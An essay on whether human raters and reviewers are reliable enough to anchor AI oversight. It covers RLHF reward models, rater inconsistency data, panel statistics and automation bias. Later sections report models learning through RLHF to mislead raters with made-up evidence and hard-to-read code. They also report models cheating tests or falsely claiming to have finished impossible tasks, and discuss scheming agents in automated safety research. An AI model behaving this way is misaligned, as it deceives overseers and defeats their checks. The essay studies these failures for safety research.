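# Can Human Judgement Serve as a Safety Baseline for AI Oversight?

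## What a human baseline is and where AI oversight relies on it

Oversight of an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. The checking starts in training, where people rate the system's answers, and continues through testing, the decision to release it, and supervision of its work afterwards. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that today this oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". A human baseline is human judgement used as the standard for measuring an AI. Researchers disagree about whether people are reliable enough for this, including about what people value, how well they reason about philosophy and long-term strategy, and how easily an AI can change their minds.

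### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose a person, usually called a rater, has to choose the better of two answers to the question of whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is short and confident. Answer B is longer, admits that the evidence is uncertain, and includes a warning for people with kidney disease that A omits. (The pair is adapted from an example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.) The rater chooses A.

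Her click becomes one row in a dataset, containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers collect large numbers of these rows for a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and criticizes them for disclosing little about how they do it.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second AI model whose only job is to predict what raters would choose. It is typically a language model with one extra layer on the end, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

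```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))
```

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5, a coin flip. A lead of 1 for answer A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The result depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

The scores are arbitrary at first. For each row, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives this penalty as the standard loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, over many rows, the predicted probabilities come to match the rates at which people in the data chose each answer.

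This is how a consistent human error gets into the scores. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) rearranges the formula so that the score gap equals the logarithm of p/(1-p), where p is the share of raters who chose A. Suppose careful pharmacists would choose B in 80 comparisons out of 100. A reward model fitted to their choices would put B ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the actual raters favour confident prose and choose A 70 times out of 100, the fitted model would instead put A ahead by about 0.85. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so the missing kidney warning affects the scores only if raters notice it and care.

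More data of the same kind would not help, because ten times as many raters with the same weakness would only estimate the 70% more precisely. Careless error is much less harmful. If the pharmacists decided one comparison in five by tossing a coin, they would still choose B 74 times out of 100, and B's lead would shrink to about 1.05 but not reverse.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset are, because raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward confident wrong answers.

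The reward model then has to score answers that no rater saw. Developers want this, and Halpern (2026) notes in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that they expect the reward model to generalise beyond its labelled examples. But if the winning answers shared a confident tone, the model may learn to give confident answers higher scores, even on questions about tax or computer code. In the last step, the system in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original system. No person looks at most of these answers. The rater who chose A finished her work long before this step, and the system now tends to give short, confident advice about medicines.

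### Other places where the judgement enters

Rating is only the most visible use of human judgement in AI training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that the training pipeline relies on human judgement at every stage, from curating the data to supervising finished systems, and name five bottlenecks in it.

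Some methods need fewer human ratings. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and an AI uses them to compare answers, so people decide on the rules instead of rating each answer. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the rater with an automatic check of the final result. Somebody still has to choose the problems and check the answer key, but an error in the key is far easier to find than a mistake in a judgement of taste.

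Even an experiment on how often human raters make mistakes relies on other people, who are better placed or better informed, to supply the correct answers. When Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 test items on safety-relevant tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, they required labels that were at least 90% accurate and based on experts or curated answer keys.

People also audit systems that are already in use. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, describes a likely arrangement in which automatic filters first screen the system's activity and a person confirms any costly action that a filter recommends. It is hard for the auditor to stay alert for rare problems when nearly everything she sees is fine, and she may never have seen the code before. Safety frameworks and regulations nonetheless require human oversight, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points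 out in reply to the idea that better-trained systems will make it unnecessary.

The decision to deploy relies much more heavily on a single judgement. An overall safety assessment, a term from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a system is to be safe. The paper defines it more narrowly, as the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment may be a formal document or one person's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the work might be divided in a programme where AI agents do much of the safety research. Early on, the agents run experiments and humans interpret the results, judging whether good behaviour in a test will carry over to real use, whether a system has learned to satisfy the metric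 without having the property it is meant to measure, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Later, the agents draft the assessments themselves, and the humans act more like a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

Several of these decisions are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and which people systematically misjudge. Fuzziness alone is no reason to distrust human judgement. People are good at recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, although that task is also fuzzy because nobody can write down the exact rule.

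Finally, people supply the values that the system should serve. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* argues that no better source could exist, because humans are accurate by definition in this one respect. On its account, a human value has to be one that humans actually hold, and if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. The essay allows that people can be mistaken about their own values and about what those values imply in a real decision, which leaves a lot of room for error.

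### Two senses of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two meanings in these discussions, and arguments about human reliability can go wrong by sliding between them.

In the first sense, a baseline is a reference standard. Developers treat a human verdict as the correct answer and train or score the AI against it. The rater's click on answer A works this way. So does one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues use, where the answer key is earlier participants' preferences and a new rater who disagrees with them is counted as wrong.

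In the second sense, a baseline is a risk comparison in which an AI counts as safe enough if it is no more dangerous than people would be in its place. Bowkis and colleagues use "human baseline" comparatively when they argue that reviewers will find errors in automated research harder to identify than errors in human research. They assume that human researchers make many mistakes.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist who reviews medicine orders approves two harmful ones in every thousand. Her error rate is an adequate baseline for comparing risk. If an AI system approves only one harmful order in a thousand, and its errors are no more serious than hers, the hospital has some reason to prefer it. Her decisions are inadequate as a reference standard for the same work because they are wrong on the harmful orders she misses. An AI scored on agreement with her would have to approve the same two harmful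 orders to get full marks, and would lose marks for catching them. To count her errors in the first place, the hospital needs evidence other than her opinion, such as what happened to the patients.

The measurements of Shi and colleagues have the same shape, although they concern accuracy and not danger. Committees of three human raters got 62.5% of the items right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. As a level to match, the committee is usable, and Sonnet matches it. As an answer key it would be poor: on 15.5% of the items the committee was wrong and Sonnet right, so a developer who graded by the committee would mark all of those correct answers as errors. (The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which both sides make mistakes, so the percentages say little about easier work.)

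Conversely, a person can be an excellent reference standard without being a safe model for a powerful AI. A woman writing to her sister is an excellent judge of which of two drafts better expresses what she wants to say, but an AI with her motives and far more power than she has might not be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that human-like motives with even minor flaws would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, though it argues that developers don't need to build systems like that. Showing that an AI is no worse than a person is therefore reassuring only where people in the same position would be tolerably safe.

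### The roles that people play

In this debate, "humans" may mean an engineer, a paid rater, a customer or the whole species. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, separates three roles in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post of 24 July 2026. Dai says people "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets" for powerful AI.

A builder decides what to make and how. In *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) have this role partly in mind when they warn that errors of judgement can undermine safety work itself, possibly with catastrophic results. An overseer rates, audits, approves or corrects the system. The alignment target is the person, group or set of values that the system is meant to serve, and it need not be anyone who works on or uses the system.

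Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, made a related distinction in an exchange with Dai about iterated amplification, a scheme in which people use AI assistance to train successively stronger systems. One person trains the system to reason in a helpful and correctable way, and another later uses it and wants help getting what she really wants. Christiano compared the first to a Google engineer and the second to a visitor to Google's website.

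Flaws in trainers and flaws in users call for different remedies. A company can select its trainers, teach them, check their work against one another's and design the procedure so that their remaining flaws do less damage. Christiano thought theoretical progress might even make the trainer's role unnecessary. The user can't be replaced by a highly trained supervisor, because the system would then be serving someone else. For users, Christiano suggested learning what corrupts people's values, building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want than at manipulating them, and changing institutions.

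### The claim in its strongest recent form

Dai's criticism applies to all three roles. He has long argued that many AI safety problems have counterparts in people, which he calls human safety problems, and that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. *The Long (Self-)Correction* now lists eight flaws to argue for a long period of repair before anyone builds very powerful AI. The classification in the right-hand column is not Dai's, and some flaws fit more than one heading.

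| | The flaw, in brief | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People have no workable moral framework; consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems | Values, philosophy |
| 2 | People are bad at philosophy and at strategy over long horizons | Philosophy, strategy |
| 3 | They do not realise how bad they are at both, and act as if they were competent | Calibration |
| 4 | Morality in practice is a status game that mostly discourages careful strategy and philosophy | Values |
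| 5 | Desires for power and status, which one person can satisfy only at another's expense, drive much behaviour, and people planning for the future rarely discuss them | Values |
| 6 | People are easy to manipulate, and can also lead themselves astray, through flattery, plausible arguments, infatuation or hero worship | Resistance to manipulation |
| 7 | They do not understand what philosophy is, and so do not know how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle | Philosophy |
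| 8 | They underrate how flawed they are and how the human and AI problems interlock, and so trust partial solutions | Calibration, strategy |

Dai's examples of the third flaw are FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He says both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. For the eighth flaw, his examples of partial solutions include making AI obey humans or a favourite moral theory, and making sure the right people win the race to build it.

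Dai lists only flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. He therefore leaves out ordinary ignorance and the failure of large groups to coordinate on good policies, although he thinks both are real. This makes his claim stronger, because if he is right, giving raters better tools or more time will not answer the objection.

The flaws affect each role differently. The rater comparing two answers about medicines doesn't need a theory of ethics to do her job, so the first flaw hardly affects her. The sixth does, because answer A's tone won her over. For an alignment target, the order of importance is nearly reversed. If a person's strongest wish is to have higher status than the neighbours, a system that serves that person faithfully will pursue that status, however carefully the raters did their job.

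## How reliable people are when they judge AI output

The rater who chose answer A was swayed by its confident tone, but raters go wrong in other ways too. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ, their attention runs out, they struggle to work out what would happen in other circumstances, and they can't reliably check work beyond their own expertise. It is useful to separate these errors because a developer can reduce some of them by asking more people, while others stay the same size however many people answer.

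### Biased and context-sensitive judgement

One simple way to check a rater's reliability is to ask the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI systems to use remembered information about users, did this with ten participants. Three days later, they compared the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

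A rater who tossed a coin both times would agree with herself 50% of the time. A rater who has a usual favourite in each pair, and picks it with probability p on each occasion, would agree with herself with probability p² + (1-p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. So the result is roughly what we would expect from raters who pick their favourite four times out of five. This estimate ignores the "about the same" option, and with only 75 comparisons the margin of error is at least ten percentage points either way. Close calls were the main problem. Judgements that one answer was "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where somebody had called one answer "much better".

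*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, to compare the scores that the same person gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale. A gap of at least 15 points counted as an inconsistency. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and on 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

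The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because over half of those 673 cases involve prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness. The 281 cases where the prompts differed only in wording are a better measure. Among these, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart, and another 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls a harm score of 100, and gave the same request in other words a 0.

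Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between kinds of inconsistency in people's ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. One rater, for example, scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One person scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

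A constructed preference can still be useful. If a rater prefers answer A in 75% of the contexts in which she might see it, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it may be defensible. They worry about preferences that vary with things the AI should not learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

Psychologists have documented many effects that distort people's judgement. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list three that they think contaminate feedback on AI: an irrelevant extra option changes which of two others people prefer, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they have found something good enough. They add that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, so the effects may not be as large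 there as in the laboratory. For AI answers specifically, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a bias towards longer answers, because they look more helpful, and a bias towards fluent wrong ones. It suggests controlling for length in evaluations and checking facts.

### Plural and contested values

Two careful raters can also disagree because they want different things or because they read the instructions differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information and the other for emotional support. Each may be consistent, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the two explanations call for different responses. A developer may want to represent several views or personalise the system if people's values differ, but should rewrite the question if they have only understood "helpful" differently.

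In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was -0.65. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because more inconsistent raters also tend to be more permissive.

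That conclusion seems right for the aggregate, but it is less clear that the permissive ratings are the mistaken ones. A person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself, so the scale alone could produce part of the correlation. Someone who thinks that harm depends heavily on details will also move her score more between similar prompts, and removing her would discard a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The filter is therefore unlikely to remove a recognisable social or political group, though the raters it removes could still have a different attitude to harm. The researchers leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

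### Limited attention and throughput

Checking AI output is repetitive work. In one task of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people judged whether plans written by an AI agent were safe. In the unaided condition, each of the 640 plans received three ratings, and only 11 people did the rating, so each person judged about 175 plans on average. The researchers recruited from an online pool and advertised $15 for a session of about an hour.

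Some raters don't read the replies they are rating. When an AI reply merely repeated the user's prompt, one person in PRISM scored it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. In the memory study, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements (15.5%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main explanation for raters' inconsistency. Only 4 of their 44 contradictory cases looked like confusion about the task, and they report inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items. Developers are therefore unlikely to fix most of the problem by dropping careless raters.

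Changes in attention can also affect all raters in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change raters' state during a session and so systematically distort their labels. For example, if all raters see the long technical answers at the end of a session, when they are tired, they might all favor whichever answer is easier to read. They would then make similar mistakes, and their agreement would make the labels look reliable. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and the size of its effect in real training data is uncertain.

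Giving people more time might make their judgements more reliable, but AISI's researchers treat this as an open question, since more time per item also means fewer ratings. Shi and colleagues found that raters who took substantially longer were not consistently more accurate, although the slower conditions also differed in the help that raters received. Reviewers are likely to face pressure to work faster anyway. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce research much faster than humans do, and reviewers who have to get through it quickly will miss more.

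### Limited counterfactual reasoning

People judging an answer often have to work out what would happen if somebody acted on it, or what the system would have done in a different situation. They can be good at this when the consequences are concrete. Shi and colleagues found that unaided committees of three people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time on detailed unsafe plans from SafeAgentBench, a set of tasks for AI systems that control robots.

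PluriHarms similarly tested whether raters could tell which prompt in each of four pairs was more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers decided which prompt was worse, so a few of those raters may have disagreed with them.

Deciding whether to release a powerful system requires much harder judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI agent is not scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents work, and if that theory is false, they may provide no evidence at all. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will miss this and conclude that the risk is very low. The reviewer also has to imagine how the agent would behave in situations that no test can safely reproduce. It would be hard to score people's accuracy on this task,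 because the correct answer may become known only after the system is in use.

### Verification limited by expertise

An overseer is most useful when the AI is wrong and she is right, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. Shi and colleagues' unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, so a developer who relied on them would have missed nearly two-thirds of Sonnet's errors. The committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of all items.

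These raters were not specialists, and the items were deliberately hard, so a team of experts might do much better. The committees also corrected the AI relatively well on items about deception and relatively poorly on items about bias and fairness. Still, the figure is evidence against the idea that a person who is about as accurate as an AI will catch most of its mistakes.

The committees did even worse on these items when they could see an AI's suggestions. With one form of AI help, their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and with another, which used Google's Gemini, their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on the items that the models got right, so overall accuracy changed by only a couple of points, too little to reveal the problem. Accuracy also fell on the unsafe robot plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind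 of help and to 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues could not establish that participants had been assigned at random, and they call the comparison observational, but the pattern is what automation bias would produce. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement, and researchers documented it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

Experts can also agree on a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although evidence for it was lacking. Most gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Consulting more physicists in 1880 would have made the mistake look better supported.

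The answer keys that researchers use to measure human reliability have the same problem. Shi and colleagues required 90% label accuracy, which is a sensible threshold but allows one label in ten to be wrong. Suppose that a key for yes-or-no questions is wrong on 10% of them, at random. A perfect judge would score 90%, and a judge who is actually right 70% of the time would score 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 24. The problem is worse if the judges share the misconceptions of the people who wrote the key, because the judges then get credit for their mistakes.

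Scoring can go wrong even with a good answer key. For one dataset about cultural knowledge, Shi and colleagues' software accepted ratings only in a strict format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the ratings from unaided participants, who typed freely, but only 0.08% from participants in one assisted condition, whose form limited what they could enter. The difference accounted for most of the assisted condition's apparent advantage on the dataset. The researchers caught the problem, relaxed the format and recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings.

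### Random error and shared error

Suppose that 25 judges each score the safety of answer A from 0 to 100. Each judge's score has a random error with standard deviation s, so its variance is s². If the errors of any two judges have correlation c, the variance of the average of n judges is:

```
variance of the average = s² × (c + (1 - c)/n)
```

The variance of the judges' summed errors is the sum of n variances of s², one for each judge, and n(n-1) covariances of c × s², one for each ordered pair of different judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, which simplifies to the expression above.

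Suppose 25 judges' scores are averaged, and each judge's error has a standard deviation, s, of 10 points. If the errors are independent, their correlation, c, is 0 and the variance of the average is 100/25 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2.0 points. If c is 0.3, the variance is 100 × (0.3 + 0.7/25) = 32.8 and the standard deviation is about 5.7, so the average is about as precise as that of three independent judges. Adding another 75 judges would reduce the standard deviation to about 5.5, which is already close to the lower limit of √30 for any number of judges.

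| Judges | Standard deviation if c = 0 | Standard deviation if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

A correlation of 0.3 is an illustration and not a measurement. Judges' errors are likely to be correlated to some degree, though, if only because some items are harder than others for everyone. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of an AI model, which presumably have less in common than two human raters do. (That figure concerns right and wrong answers, so one can't put it straight into a formula about scores.)

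The formula leaves out constant bias. If all 25 judges add 8 points to any answer with a confident tone, their average for those answers is 8 points too high, and so is the average of 25,000 judges. If the 13-point gap in PluriHarms reflects a real lean towards permissiveness, part of that lean will remain in any average that includes the inconsistent raters.

A more sophisticated statistical model might help, for example by giving each rater her own reliability parameter or allowing for items that are unusually hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such tools but argue that they blur an important difference between a response that contains no information about values and one that is informative only for a particular wording. A more basic limitation is that patterns of agreement can't reveal a bias that all the raters share equally. To find it, the developer needs evidence from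 outside the panel, as the hospital did to count its pharmacist's errors.

### What panels, training and rubrics can fix

Most people who defend human oversight would use panels of trained raters with clear instructions, rather than rely on one hurried rater. There is some evidence that this works.

Shi and colleagues found by accident that larger panels voted more accurately. On a set of factual questions, leftover data from an earlier round had given the unaided condition about seven ratings per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The larger panels' advantage reversed the apparent effect of AI assistance until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

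Whether a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge depends on how likely each judge is to be right. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote among three judges will be right 64.8% of the time, and among seven, 71.0%. If the question is misleading and each judge has only a 40% chance, the same panels will be right 35.2% and 29.0% of the time. Adding judges therefore makes a panel less accurate on the questions that fool most people, which are the ones where an overseer most needs help.

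The level of agreement within a panel is not a dependable warning sign of errors either. Shi and colleagues tested how well it separated their committees' correct answers from the incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, the correct one has the higher agreement about 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

Raters on a panel can discuss an item before judging it, or their judgements can be weighted by confidence. AISI proposes to study whether either method helps, and cites earlier work in which discussion had an outsize effect on a group's accuracy. It lists both as open problems for AI training. Discussion could also make errors more correlated, if one persuasive rater convinces the others of a mistaken judgement.

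Clear instructions and good forms are probably the easiest improvement. In the cultural knowledge dataset, a form that constrained the input cut unreadable answers from about a quarter to almost none, though that was a clerical problem. A rubric that spells out what "helpful" means should reduce disagreements about the word, but it can also introduce a shared bias. If raters must give points for completeness, those who follow the rubric will all lean towards longer answers, and the developer will see their agreement go up.

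*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training raters with calibration tasks, auditing them periodically for drift, and using expert labels where fluent writing might hide mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think such measures are worthwhile but probably not enough for the hardest safety judgements. Among these measures they include the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They doubt the measures are enough because they consider human judgement fundamentally limited, which is an argument about the nature of the task and not an experimental result.

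To get such results, they suggest that researchers choose problems that a specialist can judge easily and a layperson can't, use the specialist's verdicts as the answer key, and measure how much training and structured discussion each improve the laypeople's judgements. The measurements would apply at least to people who start out below the specialist's level.

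## Why errors grow when AI is trained to win human approval

The raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment judged a fixed set of items. During training, the AI's outputs change in response to reviewers' verdicts, so a reviewer who judges one batch well may be much less reliable on the next.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 pieces of work, of which 50 are sound and 50 are flawed. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound pieces and 20% of the flawed ones. That lets through 45 sound pieces and 10 flawed ones, so 82% of the work that passes is sound. Now suppose that training on the reviewers' verdicts raises the pass rate of flawed work to 70%, while half the work is still flawed. Then 45 sound pieces and 35 flawed ones pass, and only 56% of the work that passes is sound. A developer who tracks only approval will see an improvement, from 55 passes to 80.

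Reviewers can approve a larger share of flawed work without getting any worse at their job. Suppose they pass 10% of pieces with an obvious flaw and 80% of pieces with a subtle one. If one flawed piece in seven has a subtle flaw, they pass 20% of flawed work overall. If six in seven do, they pass 70%. Training shifts the mix toward subtle flaws because it makes outputs that resemble the approved ones more common.

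The example's result depends heavily on holding the share of sound work at half. Reviewers approve sound work most often, so a system that can do the task properly can win approval by doing so. Suppose that each round of training makes each kind of work more common in proportion to its pass rate. After two rounds, the system would be much better, with 89% of its work sound. But reviewers would pass about 74% of the remaining flawed work, because nearly all of it would have subtle flaws, which they tend to miss. Approval is most likely to rise without any gain in quality when the system can't do the task, or when looking right is much easier to learn than being right.

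Too much training can also undo earlier gains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes over-optimisation, in which raising the reward model's score makes the system more useful at first, then less useful. A mild symptom was that early chatbots overused stock phrases such as "Certainly!".

### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every automatic test for the problem (about 34 on average).

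For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

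Then people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

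| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance on a question with two possible answers. They were not trying less hard; in the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

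Wen and colleagues also looked at how the raters went wrong. The trained reading model was better at making up evidence, such as convincing statistics. It also argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

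For comparison, the researchers trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness rose, and the raters' tendency to accept wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model misleading.

### A failed replication and later evidence

The reading result now looks much weaker than it did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. Using GPT-4o's judgement, they estimated that the shortened text contained too little information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models,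 which did not see the passage at all, could not have recognised a correct answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passage. They also had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to above 70%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original training. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

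They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. Still, they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one for now, although it comes from ten raters and a small model.

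Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. The critics answered that the paper never mentions either choice, and that a company would treat both as bugs. That seems right for ordinary chatbot training, but the setup is a reasonable model of a task where the system can't find the answer and the judge can't check it. The system learned to be persuasive under those conditions, and learned to answer correctly when the information was restored.

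Two papers from 2025 support the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit*, RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, it also increased weasel words by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. *RLHS* attributes part of the problem to the fact that raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they reward advice that sounds as if it will work. It proposes that raters give feedback after seeing a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice.

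More recent systems also fake success on tasks they can't complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' reports from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Training for human approval may not be the cause, since automatic tests can also reward cheating. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

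### When the work is safety research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the selection argument to research on whether AI systems are safe. In the plan they criticise, developers start with an AI agent that they have confirmed is not scheming. It helps gather evidence that its successor is not scheming, the successor does the same for the next agent, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. Before developers deploy each new agent, the overall safety assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 of the systems rated 99% likely to be safe are safe. The assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research, since that agent will help to assess its own successor.

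The argument assumes that no agent deliberately sabotages the research. An agent may still cut corners, for example by cheating on a test, but it has no hidden long-term plan. So people can't dismiss the argument just because they doubt that AI systems will ever scheme. Refuting the argument also wouldn't remove the danger of sabotage.

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing experiment code, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. The argument depends on the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which people systematically misjudge.

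Judgements in safety research include what a test says about real use, how to weigh the evidence as a whole, and which lines of research deserve more money and time. The evidence comes from proxies, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately given flaws, because researchers can't let a possibly dangerous system have the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Work that looks clear-cut also involves smaller judgements of the same kind. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous case.

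If developers train an agent on people's flawed judgements of these tasks, its research will contain errors that human reviewers tend to miss. Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's errors would be harder to spot.

Optimisation pressure is the selection effect described at the start of this section. It has the best experimental support of the five, but the experiments covered reading, programming and chatbot answers, so applying their results to safety research is an inference.

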